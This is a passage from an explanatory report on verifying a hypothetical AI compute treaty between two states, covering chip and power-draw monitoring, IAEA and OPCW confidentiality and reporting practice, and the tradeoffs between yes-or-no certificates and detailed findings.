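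Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea behind the warhead test with glass tubes, might eventually make the room unnecessary, because the certifier would never handle A's data. But the proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one passage of 2,048 tokens, or short pieces of text. Random sampling would reduce the number of proofs needed. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could prove enough sampled requests each day to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests answered by 200,000 chips broke the rules. These figures cover only answering requests, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

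### Checking chips that A says were idle

A rerun can test work that A declared, but it cannot show that a supposedly idle chip did nothing, and it cannot easily show that a declared job used all of a chip's capacity. Baker and colleagues would therefore measure the chips from outside. If a declared job runs too slowly or uses more electricity than it needs, the chips may also be doing something else.

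*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November test of this idea. A sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns produced by permitted activity (idling and running a language model), then raised an alarm at anything else. Although it was given no examples of AI training, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

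Two other teams in 2026 taught programs to recognise training itself. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98 per cent, but that detection fell to as low as 43 per cent for some disguises the programs had not been trained on. Kimpson's method does not require predicting every disguise.

The monitor needs an accurate and complete recording of permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the alarm can sound almost constantly, so the fault is easy to notice. If A corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The certifier can test the monitor with a known training job, but this does not reveal every kind of corruption.

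The experiment involved one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. If each of A's 120,000 chips had such a sensor and produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the certifier would receive more than 13,000 an hour. This rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a much lower rate would produce too many alarms to investigate by hand. For now, the sensors would probably be more useful for choosing which hours to rerun than for accusing anybody.

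### How the three designs differ

| Design | How it records the work | Where the checking happens | What works now | What needs research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Features in the chips, network taps and outside sensors | Guarded computers, on or off the site | Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology | Making all the technical methods hard to evade |
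| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing, network fingerprints or both | A neutral data centre | Confidential computing between cooperating organisations | Securing the building, and making network equipment both sides accept |
| Cankaya | Network taps, with optional checks of the chips' memory | A closed room in A's data centre | Commercial taps and exact reruns of a small model | Securing the taps and the room, and rerunning large training jobs |

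Baker and colleagues want several layers that could each verify compliance alone, so that the system would still work if one failed. Three independent layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same guards and cameras may protect more than one of them.

Cankaya's design requires the least trust in the other side's electronics, so it best suits the United States and China. It is also the least settled, because it is still a working draft, which Cankaya published partly to find its flaws. Harack and colleagues think equipment separate from the AI chips might take only months to design and install with a focused effort. Changing the chips themselves would take years.

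Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they expect smaller violations to require more precise and more intrusive checks. At the slower speed, 3,000 chips working for 90 days would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, nine times A's limit. A method that works well at that scale might therefore miss a smaller run that breaks A's agreement.

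### Chips that A never declared

None of this equipment can monitor a site that A has not declared, so the certifier would still need to search separately for hidden data centres. Besides tracing chips from the factory, Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. These methods do not depend on A's record of its own work, but it is hard to know how many people involved in a secret project would talk.

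A could also split a violation between unexplained hours at declared sites and a hidden site, keeping each part too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the threshold for each search at half the overall limit. Under A's agreement, the certifier would then have to look for hidden runs of 5 × 10^23 operations, each of which 500 chips could complete in a month at the slower speed.

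## What the IAEA tells governments and what it withholds

A certifier will learn much more about State A than it is allowed to tell State B, however it gathers its evidence. The IAEA has had this problem for decades. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For most states, the public result of this work is a single sentence shared with dozens of other states.

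### The duty of secrecy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting, inspection and analysis that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their agreements follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information, and may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person.

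There are two exceptions. The IAEA may give specific information to staff who need it for their work and to the Board of Governors, the 35 member governments that oversee the agency, but only as far as the IAEA's duties require. The Board may also publish summary figures on nuclear material if the states concerned agree. Under older rules from 1965, the Board could publish a summary list of the items under safeguards without asking for consent.

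The exception for the Board matters because its members include the United States, Russia and China. If State B sat on a certifier's board, anything the staff reported there would reach B at once.

The model agreement also limits what the IAEA learns. Under paragraph 8, it may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep its most sensitive facility designs on its own premises, where inspectors may study them but not take them away. A state can also object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the Board.

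Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, the 1997 supplement that lets inspectors visit more places, requires a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which the Board must approve and periodically review. The regime has to cover the handling of information, the conditions of staff employment, and what happens after an alleged breach. IAEA employees remain bound to secrecy after they leave, but this is harder to enforce than secrecy among current staff, because the IAEA can dismiss employees who disclose secrets but has little power over those who have left.

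### From the notebook to Vienna

An inspector at a uranium fuel factory may weigh cylinders, copy figures from the operator's books and take a sample. The sample goes to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna or to one of 26 others in a network that includes laboratories in the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA labels environmental samples, such as dust, with codes, so a chemist in a rival country should not know where they came from.

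At headquarters, specialists use the weights to calculate how much material is unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the factory began the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, received 100,000, shipped 99,500 and ended with 20,470, then 30 kilograms are unaccounted for. That could easily be a measurement error if the uncertainty is 50 kilograms, but somebody has to explain it if the uncertainty is 5. Under paragraph 30 of the model agreement, the formal technical conclusion for each accounting area is the amount unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy. The IAEA sends it to the state concerned and does not publish it.

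The figure then goes to a state evaluation group, a team that sees everything the IAEA has on one country, including camera footage, trade data and satellite pictures. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how these teams also identify the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. They sort the routes by how long each would take (up to two years, two to five, or longer) and assign more inspections to the short routes that involve the most sensitive material. Several levels of managers and a committee review the resulting plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

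A cheating state would learn a lot from that analysis, so the IAEA has its own reasons for secrecy besides its duty to the states it inspects. The department even runs its new chatbot offline, on its own premises.

The IAEA's information falls into four levels, each with a different readership:

| Information | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|
| Raw measurements, sample results and facility designs | IAEA staff who need them, and the state concerned |
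| The yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, on results and difficulties | Member governments |
| Special reports on troubled cases, such as Iran | The Board and other member governments, sometimes also the UN Security Council |
| The yearly Safeguards Statement, with the conclusions | Everyone |

The Board usually receives the yearly report in June, takes note of it and authorises the release of the statement and some background. In June 2026 Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna supported this "partial release" for the 2025 edition. The whole report for 2012 nevertheless leaked to the press after the Board's meeting, according to Goldschmidt (2013), *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*.

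### What a safeguards conclusion means

A safeguards conclusion is the IAEA's yearly finding about a state. Its wording depends on the agreement in force, as the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains. The numbers here come from the IAEA's results for 2024, the latest year with a full public breakdown:

| Agreement in force | What the IAEA concluded | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
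| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Those items remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement (the five nuclear-armed NPT members) | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |
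| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | No conclusion | 15 |
| No agreement, although the NPT requires one | No conclusion | 3 |

The IAEA calls its finding about "all" nuclear material the broader conclusion. To draw it, the agency must have found no sign that declared material has gone missing, no sign of secret production at declared sites, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The narrower conclusion, about "declared" material, requires only the first two. The difference matters because a state can have an undeclared program, as Iraq did before 1991.

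In both conclusions, the IAEA turns an absence of evidence into a positive statement. "We found no indication of diversion" becomes "the material remained in peaceful activities". This step is reasonable if the inspectors looked hard enough. The IAEA's rules require it to inspect enough, complete a full evaluation and account for any anomalies before it draws a conclusion, but readers of the public statement have to trust that it did.

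The standard wording also leaves out why a state has only the narrower conclusion. For 2025 the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, while 63 with an Additional Protocol were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Ukraine did not get the broader conclusion because the war kept inspectors from some of its material, although they found nothing that suggested a weapons program. The IAEA would use the same sentence for a state that missed the broader conclusion because it had not answered the agency's questions.

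The IAEA is more candid when it has no basis for a judgement. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which simplifies their obligations. The original 1974 version suspended the state's duty to submit an opening inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that still use the old text. Nobody suspects most of these states, so it would have been easy to keep giving them clean reports. A certifier of AI programs would also need to be able to decline to draw a conclusion.

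For the United States and China, the IAEA's conclusion covers only selected facilities and excludes their weapons programs. It remains true even if the government withdraws material as the agreement allows. Certifying all the large AI data centres in both countries would therefore require each government to accept much more than it has accepted from the IAEA.

### How much the Iran report reveals

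The IAEA tells governments far more when a case goes wrong. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the damaged ones since. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board asked for a quarterly report on the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and on its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

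The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, dated 4 June 2026, estimates how much enriched uranium Iran held on 13 June 2025, when the attacks began. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, which is about 90 per cent in a typical weapon.

| Iran's enriched uranium | Kilograms |
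|---|---|
| Gas form, enriched up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, up to 20 per cent | 184.1 |
| Gas form, up to 60 per cent | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Anyone can use such figures to estimate how many bombs the material would be enough for. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain at most 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran would have enough for about ten if it enriched the material further. In a footnote, the IAEA says that inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this material and that the other 8 are an estimate. The IAEA gives no figure for the present stock because it has no way of knowing one.

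An annex names 22 nuclear facilities and the town or site of each. The main text lists seven facilities that held nuclear material and that the IAEA believes were affected by the 2025 attacks, and 13 that it believes were not. It also identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a store for uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and mentions regular vehicle traffic near the entrance, which the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images. It quotes Iran's letters to the IAEA. The IAEA admits that it does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

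The report was labelled "For official use only" until the Board lifted the restriction on 10 June, but ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) had already described it on 4 June, the date on its cover. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted from another confidential report on 13 November, the day the IAEA circulated it. An inspected state would be wise to assume that anything sent to the Board in a disputed case will become public the same day.

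### Do the reports say too little?

Pierre Goldschmidt and Olli Heinonen, both former heads of the IAEA's safeguards department, have argued that governments and the public learn too little about ordinary cases, though they object to different omissions.

Goldschmidt wants the IAEA to name states that obstruct its inspectors. The leaked report for 2012 did name some states with late paperwork. Brazil had sent more than 180 accounting reports over forty days late, or 18 per cent of those it owed. Thailand had sent 16 that late, or 81 per cent of those it owed. But the report did not name states for more serious conduct. "Several" states had delayed inspectors, limited their work, restricted environmental sampling or refused them access, and 71 states had failed to answer the IAEA's questions in time.

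Goldschmidt notes that inspectors had met this kind of obstruction in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, all of which turned out to be breaking their agreements. This is good evidence that cheats obstruct inspectors, but weaker evidence that a state which obstructs them is cheating, because Goldschmidt does not count the honest states that did the same. Goldschmidt's proposal partly allows for this by not naming states with a good reason, such as a temporary safety problem. Naming the others would reveal how they behaved but not how their facilities are designed. However, a government hiding an unrelated military secret would look like one hiding a bomb program.

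In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, Heinonen (2017) asks for something less sensitive, a measure of how well the IAEA did its own job. For the 2000 edition of the yearly report, the IAEA scored its inspections against two goals. The quantity goal was to do enough checking to notice if roughly a bomb's worth of material disappeared over the accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal was to check often enough to catch a sudden removal. Later editions contained less and less of this, as the figures for enrichment plants show:

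| Edition | What governments could learn about enrichment plants |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 6 of 9 plants and the timeliness goal at 8 |
| 2010 | They met their objectives at 11 of the 14 plants evaluated, with no split between the two goals |
| 2015 | They made 330 inspections at 16 plants, with no information on whether these met their goals |

The totals for 2010 and 2015 combine Heinonen's separate figures for states with different types of agreement. Heinonen attributes part of the change to a new method, under which the IAEA plans its work for a whole state instead of applying fixed criteria to each facility. But inspectors still had minimum goals at each facility, so the IAEA could have kept reporting the results. A sceptical government would most like to know when a clean conclusion rests on less work than planned. A missed goal means that it does,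 though not that anything has gone missing.

Heinonen's request is hard to refuse on grounds of secrecy, because the 2000 edition analysed each failure without naming the country or the plant. Statistics can still identify a state when the groups are small. One category in the 2010 edition contained a single enrichment plant, so any specialist could have identified the country from a failure recorded there. A certifier that inspected only two countries would always have this problem.

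Even the IAEA's Iran reports have been criticized as incomplete. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that follows nuclear programs, complained that the June report gave much less detail about where the enriched uranium was than IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had given in interviews. The report also left out other places where the material might be and did not discuss bombed sites that the group links to weapons work. If the group is right about the interviews, the IAEA's formal rules protected information that Grossi had already given to journalists.

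Governments can also get information directly from the inspected state, which is free to share it because the duty of secrecy binds only the inspectors. American proposals in a document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, would have required any country importing nuclear goods from the United States to make a promise. If the IAEA ever reported the country to the Board for serious deficiencies, it would give the United States all the information relevant to the inspection problems. State B could ask State A for a similar promise, and State A would have to decide whether a confidential certificate was still worth having.

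### Do they say too much?

States that fear attack see inspections as a security risk. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while threats against it continued. In November it refused to discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, which cites a report seen by the Associated Press. Iran has also accused the IAEA of leaking Iranian secrets.

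Iran's refusal may well conceal a violation, but its worry about disclosure has some basis. If Iran declared where its uranium is now, the Board's standing request would oblige the IAEA to report the location to governments, including the one that bombed Iran. An honest state in Iran's position would also object, so the objection is weak evidence either way.

The model agreement does not obviously require so much detail. Paragraph 5 lets the IAEA give the Board specific information only as far as its duties require. In principle, inspectors could see the uranium and report only that it was all there. The member governments asked for more. They also have considerable power over a state that refuses. Under paragraph 19, the Board can refer a state to the Security Council once it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, even without proof that any has.

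The Board made that finding about Iran in June 2025 and voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report the country to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and both joined Iran in warning that the decision risked politicising a technical matter.

In practice, the IAEA reports one sentence about a cooperative state and pages of detail about an uncooperative one. This gives states a useful incentive to cooperate. But the rule that sets the amount of detail is loose enough that the governments receiving the reports can demand more after a dispute has begun. If A and B wanted a certifier to keep A's secrets even when it could not give A a clean report, they would have to agree before the first inspection on what a bad report would contain.

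### How the OPCW divides its reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and its rules differ from the IAEA's. The IAEA keeps states' nuclear accounting reports to itself, whereas the OPCW routinely passes each member's yearly chemical declarations to the other members, who must protect them at the level of secrecy the OPCW has assigned. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that releasing it could do harm.

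The annex requires all employees to sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. It also forbids them to disclose confidential information after their work ends, with no time limit. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive an offender's immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself accepts no liability for what its staff leak, so a company that lost a valuable formula this way could not recover its losses from the organisation, even if the culprit were punished.

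Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex splits the report on a challenge inspection in two. The main part summarises in general terms what the inspectors did and found, and assesses the access they received. Detailed information about the suspected breach goes into an appendix, which the OPCW's staff keep and protect. At a data centre, the main part might record that inspectors found no undeclared training run, and the appendix might contain the logs they read and the building's layout.

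The inspectors submit preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to base. They show the inspected state a draft of the report's main part within 20 days of the end of the inspection and deliver the final version within 30. The OPCW's Executive Council then considers whether there was a breach. The IAEA's Board has a smaller role in the IAEA's yearly conclusions, which the agency's own staff draw. Governments on the Council would judge the most serious accusation in the treaty from a summary, while the details stayed in the appendix.

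No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows whether the Council would accept that. The appendix has a clear advantage for two rivals because it preserves the evidence in case B later disputes the result. But Part X does not specify who may open the appendix or on what grounds, and A would want to know both before letting anyone write it.

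## Choosing between a yes-or-no certificate and a detailed report

A certifier could give State B a binary attestation, which is a certificate showing only whether State A met a stated condition. It could also give a detailed finding, which adds measurements, locations, methods or unresolved questions. In a graded conclusion, which falls between the two, the certifier picks one of several agreed wordings, as the IAEA does when it refers to "all" nuclear material or only "declared" nuclear material.

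| Form | What the certifier might tell B | What B gains | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary attestation | The claim for January to March held | An answer it can use at once, with no way to judge how good the check was | At most one bit, the information in a single yes or no |
| Graded conclusion | The claim held, with moderate confidence, because inspectors could not examine two sites | Some idea of how far to rely on the answer | A few bits, and some embarrassment if the grade is low |
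| Detailed finding | Chip counts, site names, failed reruns and A's explanations | The means to check the certifier's reasoning | Facts about hardware, staff and sites that B could use against it |

Baker and colleagues describe the choice as a tradeoff between clarity and the risk of leaks. Copying a large model might take terabytes of output, so even a long written report would not leak one. But a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little training data, and a detailed finding can easily be that long.

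Grades are already coming into use for AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a set of assurance levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the higher levels, auditors get deeper access and work hard to rule out deception by the company. B would need a certificate at or near the highest level, since its main worry is that A is deceiving everyone.

### How much a clean certificate should reassure

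Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is in breach. The certifier catches 80 per cent of breaches (its detection rate) and wrongly fails 5 per cent of complying states (its false-alarm rate). After a clean certificate, the chance of a breach is

(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5 per cent

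After a failed one, it is

(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 80 per cent

Of 1,000 states like A, 200 would be in breach, and the certifier would catch 160 of them and miss 40. Of the 800 that comply, it would pass 760 and wrongly fail 40. So 800 states would get a clean certificate, including 40 in breach, and 200 would fail, including 160 in breach.

Readers who start with different levels of suspicion will still differ after seeing the same clean certificate. A general in B who first put the chance of a breach at 60 per cent should still put it at 24 per cent afterwards.

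The calculation also requires B to know how good the certifier is. With B's starting suspicion and the false-alarm rate unchanged, the detection rate has this effect:

| Detection rate | Chance of a breach after a clean certificate | Chance of a breach after a failed one |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 1 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 5 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 14 per cent | 67 per cent |
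| 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

In the last row the certifier fails cheats and honest states equally often, so its answer is worthless. If B received only the word "clean", it could not tell which row applied.

A run of clean certificates reassures B less if B is unsure how well the checks detect breaches. Suppose that any breach would last all year, and that A gets four clean certificates in a row. If B knows that each check has an independent 80 per cent chance of detecting a breach, its suspicion should fall to about 0.05 per cent. If B thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent, its suspicion should fall only to about 6 per cent, because a poor method could easily miss a breach four times in a row.

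A certifier should therefore publish its methods and error rates even if it hides all of A's data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies' reports on their AI models at the end of 2025 frequently left out outside evaluators' methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Harack and colleagues suggest a workable division for a treaty, in which both sides may inspect the checking equipment but some of the test content stays secret. For example, the certifier could publish how many pieces of A's record it reruns without revealing which ones it will pick.

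Keeping a low detection rate secret would mostly hide it from B, because A hosts the inspections and has probably found their weak points already. Publishing the rate might still encourage a cheat.

An error rate means little unless the certifier also states the size of violation it applies to. On the assumptions used earlier, rerunning 1,120 chip-hours of A's record would catch a forbidden run of 10^24 operations 95 per cent of the time. If A did half of that run at a hidden site, the same check would catch the other half only 78 per cent of the time.

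The published rate has to cover tampering as well as random error. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models a warhead inspection in which the inspectors choose one or two information barriers from a pool that the host supplies. The model allows for imperfect authentication, so its calculation includes the chance that a rigged device goes undetected.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that conclusions drawn from electricity readings also depend on assumptions. A verifier who knows only the power use and the declared number format can rule out little. Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware narrows the possibilities, but the verifier still cannot measure how much energy each hidden operation would use, because the cheat chooses how to run it. Two certifiers could read the same meter and justifiably reach different conclusions, so B needs to know what each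 one assumed.

### The case for a single bit

The best argument for yes-or-no answers is that they leave little to steal. Even a spy on B's side of the exchange would learn only what B was entitled to know.

A one-word answer is also harder to misread. Even if A were honest, a detailed report would often list a failed rerun or two, and B's more suspicious generals could cite these as proof of cheating. A certifier that knew the normal failure rate could better judge whether the failures mattered.

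Automation is also easier, at least for some checks. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments that predicted the exact output of language models on four types of Nvidia chip. When outputs are this predictable, an operator can't blame a mismatch on noise, and a computer can mark each rerun as a pass or a fail. Like Cankaya's, these experiments covered models answering requests, not training.

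Vague grades can even leave the public better informed, because more people agree to the test. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, demonstrate this with sellers who know their own quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who must bear a cost *c* to be certified. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality *x* gains *x* − *c* by applying. If everyone below *x* stays away, buyers assume that an uncertified product has quality *x*/2. The seller who is just willing to apply therefore has *x* = 2*c*, and everyone below that stays out. The public's average squared error is then (2/3)*c*³. With a simple pass mark at one half, every seller above it applies, and the error is 1/48. Pass-fail grading is more informative once *c* exceeds about 0.31. (In this example it is better still to give most successful sellers a plain pass and publish exact scores for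 the best.)

Real labels fit the pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in richer countries gave more than a few levels of detail. All five mandatory labels did, though that is a small sample.

Before State A signs a treaty, it resembles these sellers. If its records were honest but untidy, it might accept a pass-fail check but refuse one that published a score. The comparison is loose because Harbaugh and Rasmusen exclude tests in which one bad result means overall failure. A's inspection would be such a test, since a single forbidden training run would break the agreement. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that participation is voluntary. Once A had committed to inspections, there would be less reason to withhold detail to keep it participating.

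### What a single bit costs

A binary certificate is easier to falsify than a detailed report, because only one word has to change, while the report's figures have to agree with one another and with what B already knows. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses an official body that sometimes reports honestly and sometimes releases whatever its political leader wants, and the audience cannot tell which. Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A controls the certifier's answer and would always make it "clean". On the figures above, B's estimate of the chance of a breach after a clean certificate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. This happens even if B has no evidence of corruption and only doubts the certifier's independence.

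Officials would face the strongest pressure to round down near the threshold. A run of 0.99 × 10^24 operations and one of 1.01 × 10^24 produce almost equally capable models, but the first would earn a clean certificate and the second might start a crisis.

Many small answers can also add up to a large leak. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside confidential-computing hardware and examines private files for an outside questioner. The auditor can reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", and a filter blocks anything else. Rowstron, who works at the British research agency ARIA, tested a prototype on the software behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code did what the paper described.

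A dishonest questioner could ask whether the first digit of a secret key was 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. Each reply is one of four words, so it carries at most two bits. Forty questions can reveal at most 80 bits, which is far too little to copy a model. But the limit applies to each session, and four sessions could in principle reveal a 256-bit encryption key.

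Specifying a location takes even fewer bits. A grid with points roughly a mile apart covers North Korea in 151,200 points, and 18 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. A treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit their number over its whole life. It could also combine the answers. Separate quarterly verdicts on A's twelve data centres would give B up to 48 bits a year, while a single quarterly verdict on the whole program would give B at most four. B would not learn from the combined verdict which site had failed, so the certifier would have to investigate the failure itself.

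### Who gains from revealing little

A certifier may have its own reasons to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that chooses what to disclose about the parties who pay it, who already know their own quality. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the value of the trade.

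For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. If the certificate confirms only that a product meets a very low standard, buyers will pay 50, the average, for a certified one. Every seller would then pay nearly 50 for the certificate. A seller whose product was worth 20 would not pay that much for a report that revealed its exact value.

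Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A treaty body would not normally sell certificates for profit, so this result does not predict its behavior. It could still benefit from vagueness, since short reports cause fewer quarrels with the governments that fund it and give it access. Competition would be risky because A might choose the most lenient certifier. B's intelligence agencies are a safer check, because they can compare the certifier's answers with what they learn themselves.

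The inspected state has a similar interest in the design of the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60 per cent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

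State A could do the same. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is in breach, and would feel reassured if that fell to 10 per cent. A perfect test would give A a clean certificate 80 per cent of the time. A would prefer a weaker test that never failed a complying state but caught only 56 per cent of breaches, because it would give A a clean certificate 89 per cent of the time, and each one would still lower B's estimate to 10 per cent.

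Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, that the judge knows how the investigation works, and that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result. A government usually knows whether it is cheating, so their model fits best when two states are negotiating a treaty and neither knows what its future leaders will do. The danger is greater if A can also conceal how weak the test is.

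*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) reaches a related conclusion about sellers who choose their own tests and decide whether to disclose the results. Simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner who wanted better information would raise the standard. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to let B help write the test, even if B never sees the data.

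The amount a certifier discloses can also affect how producers behave, as *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds for producers who choose their own quality. If B learns only that A stayed below 10^24 operations, A gets no credit for stopping at 10^23.

### A third answer for "unable to conclude"

A certifier limited to "clean" and "failed" has to put every unresolved case under one of them. Suppose the answers would fall like this if it could also say that it was unable to conclude, with B again starting at 20 per cent:

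| Answer | How often, if A is in breach | How often, if A complies | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 per cent | 88 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Unable to conclude | 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Failed | 60 per cent | 2 per cent | 88 per cent |

Letting the certifier report a case as unresolved makes both its clean and its failed certificates more reliable. If it had to count unresolved cases as clean, the chance of a breach after a clean certificate would rise from 3 to 9 per cent. If it had to count them as failures, the chance of a breach after a failed certificate would drop from 88 to 65 per cent.

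A yes-or-no certificate is hard on an honest state that fails to satisfy the inspectors, because B's suspicion more than doubles. In an AI program, the failure could have many innocent causes, such as a broken sensor, a lost log or checking computers that disagree. Rowstron's auditor separates "Unsure" from "Error", which hints at the cause. A certifier could go a little further and choose from a short agreed list of reasons: that A refused access, that equipment failed, or that the evidence conflicted. With "clean" and "failed", there would be five possible answers, which still convey less than three bits.

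A cheating state would much rather get "unable to conclude" than "failed", and might break the equipment on purpose to get it, so an inconclusive result needs consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest that after an ambiguous result the inspected state could let the tests output more information, or allow more people to examine its declarations. They also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from building a large violation out of several ambiguous ones. An agreement might require such steps automatically after two inconclusive quarters in a row. The certifier should also publish how often it answers "unable to conclude", because officials who fear both governments may find that the safest answer.

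A third answer besides yes and no would suit an AI program well. It probably matters more there than in older treaties, because the methods are new and will often fail for mundane reasons.

### Evidence under seal

A certifier could issue short reports and keep the details in case of a dispute. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to do this for North Korea, which was unwilling to give the United States a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks. North Korea would write the whole list, hand over a short string of characters that fixed the list's contents, and reveal the entries one at a time.

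The string comes from a Merkle tree. A computer makes a digital fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, and makes a new fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, which the state publishes. To open an entry later, the state reveals it along with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. Anyone can then recalculate the final fingerprint and confirm that the entry was in the original list, without learning about the others. Each entry also includes two random numbers. The first is secret, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about the entry. The second comes from the other side and proves that the state did not prepare the entry before receiving that number.

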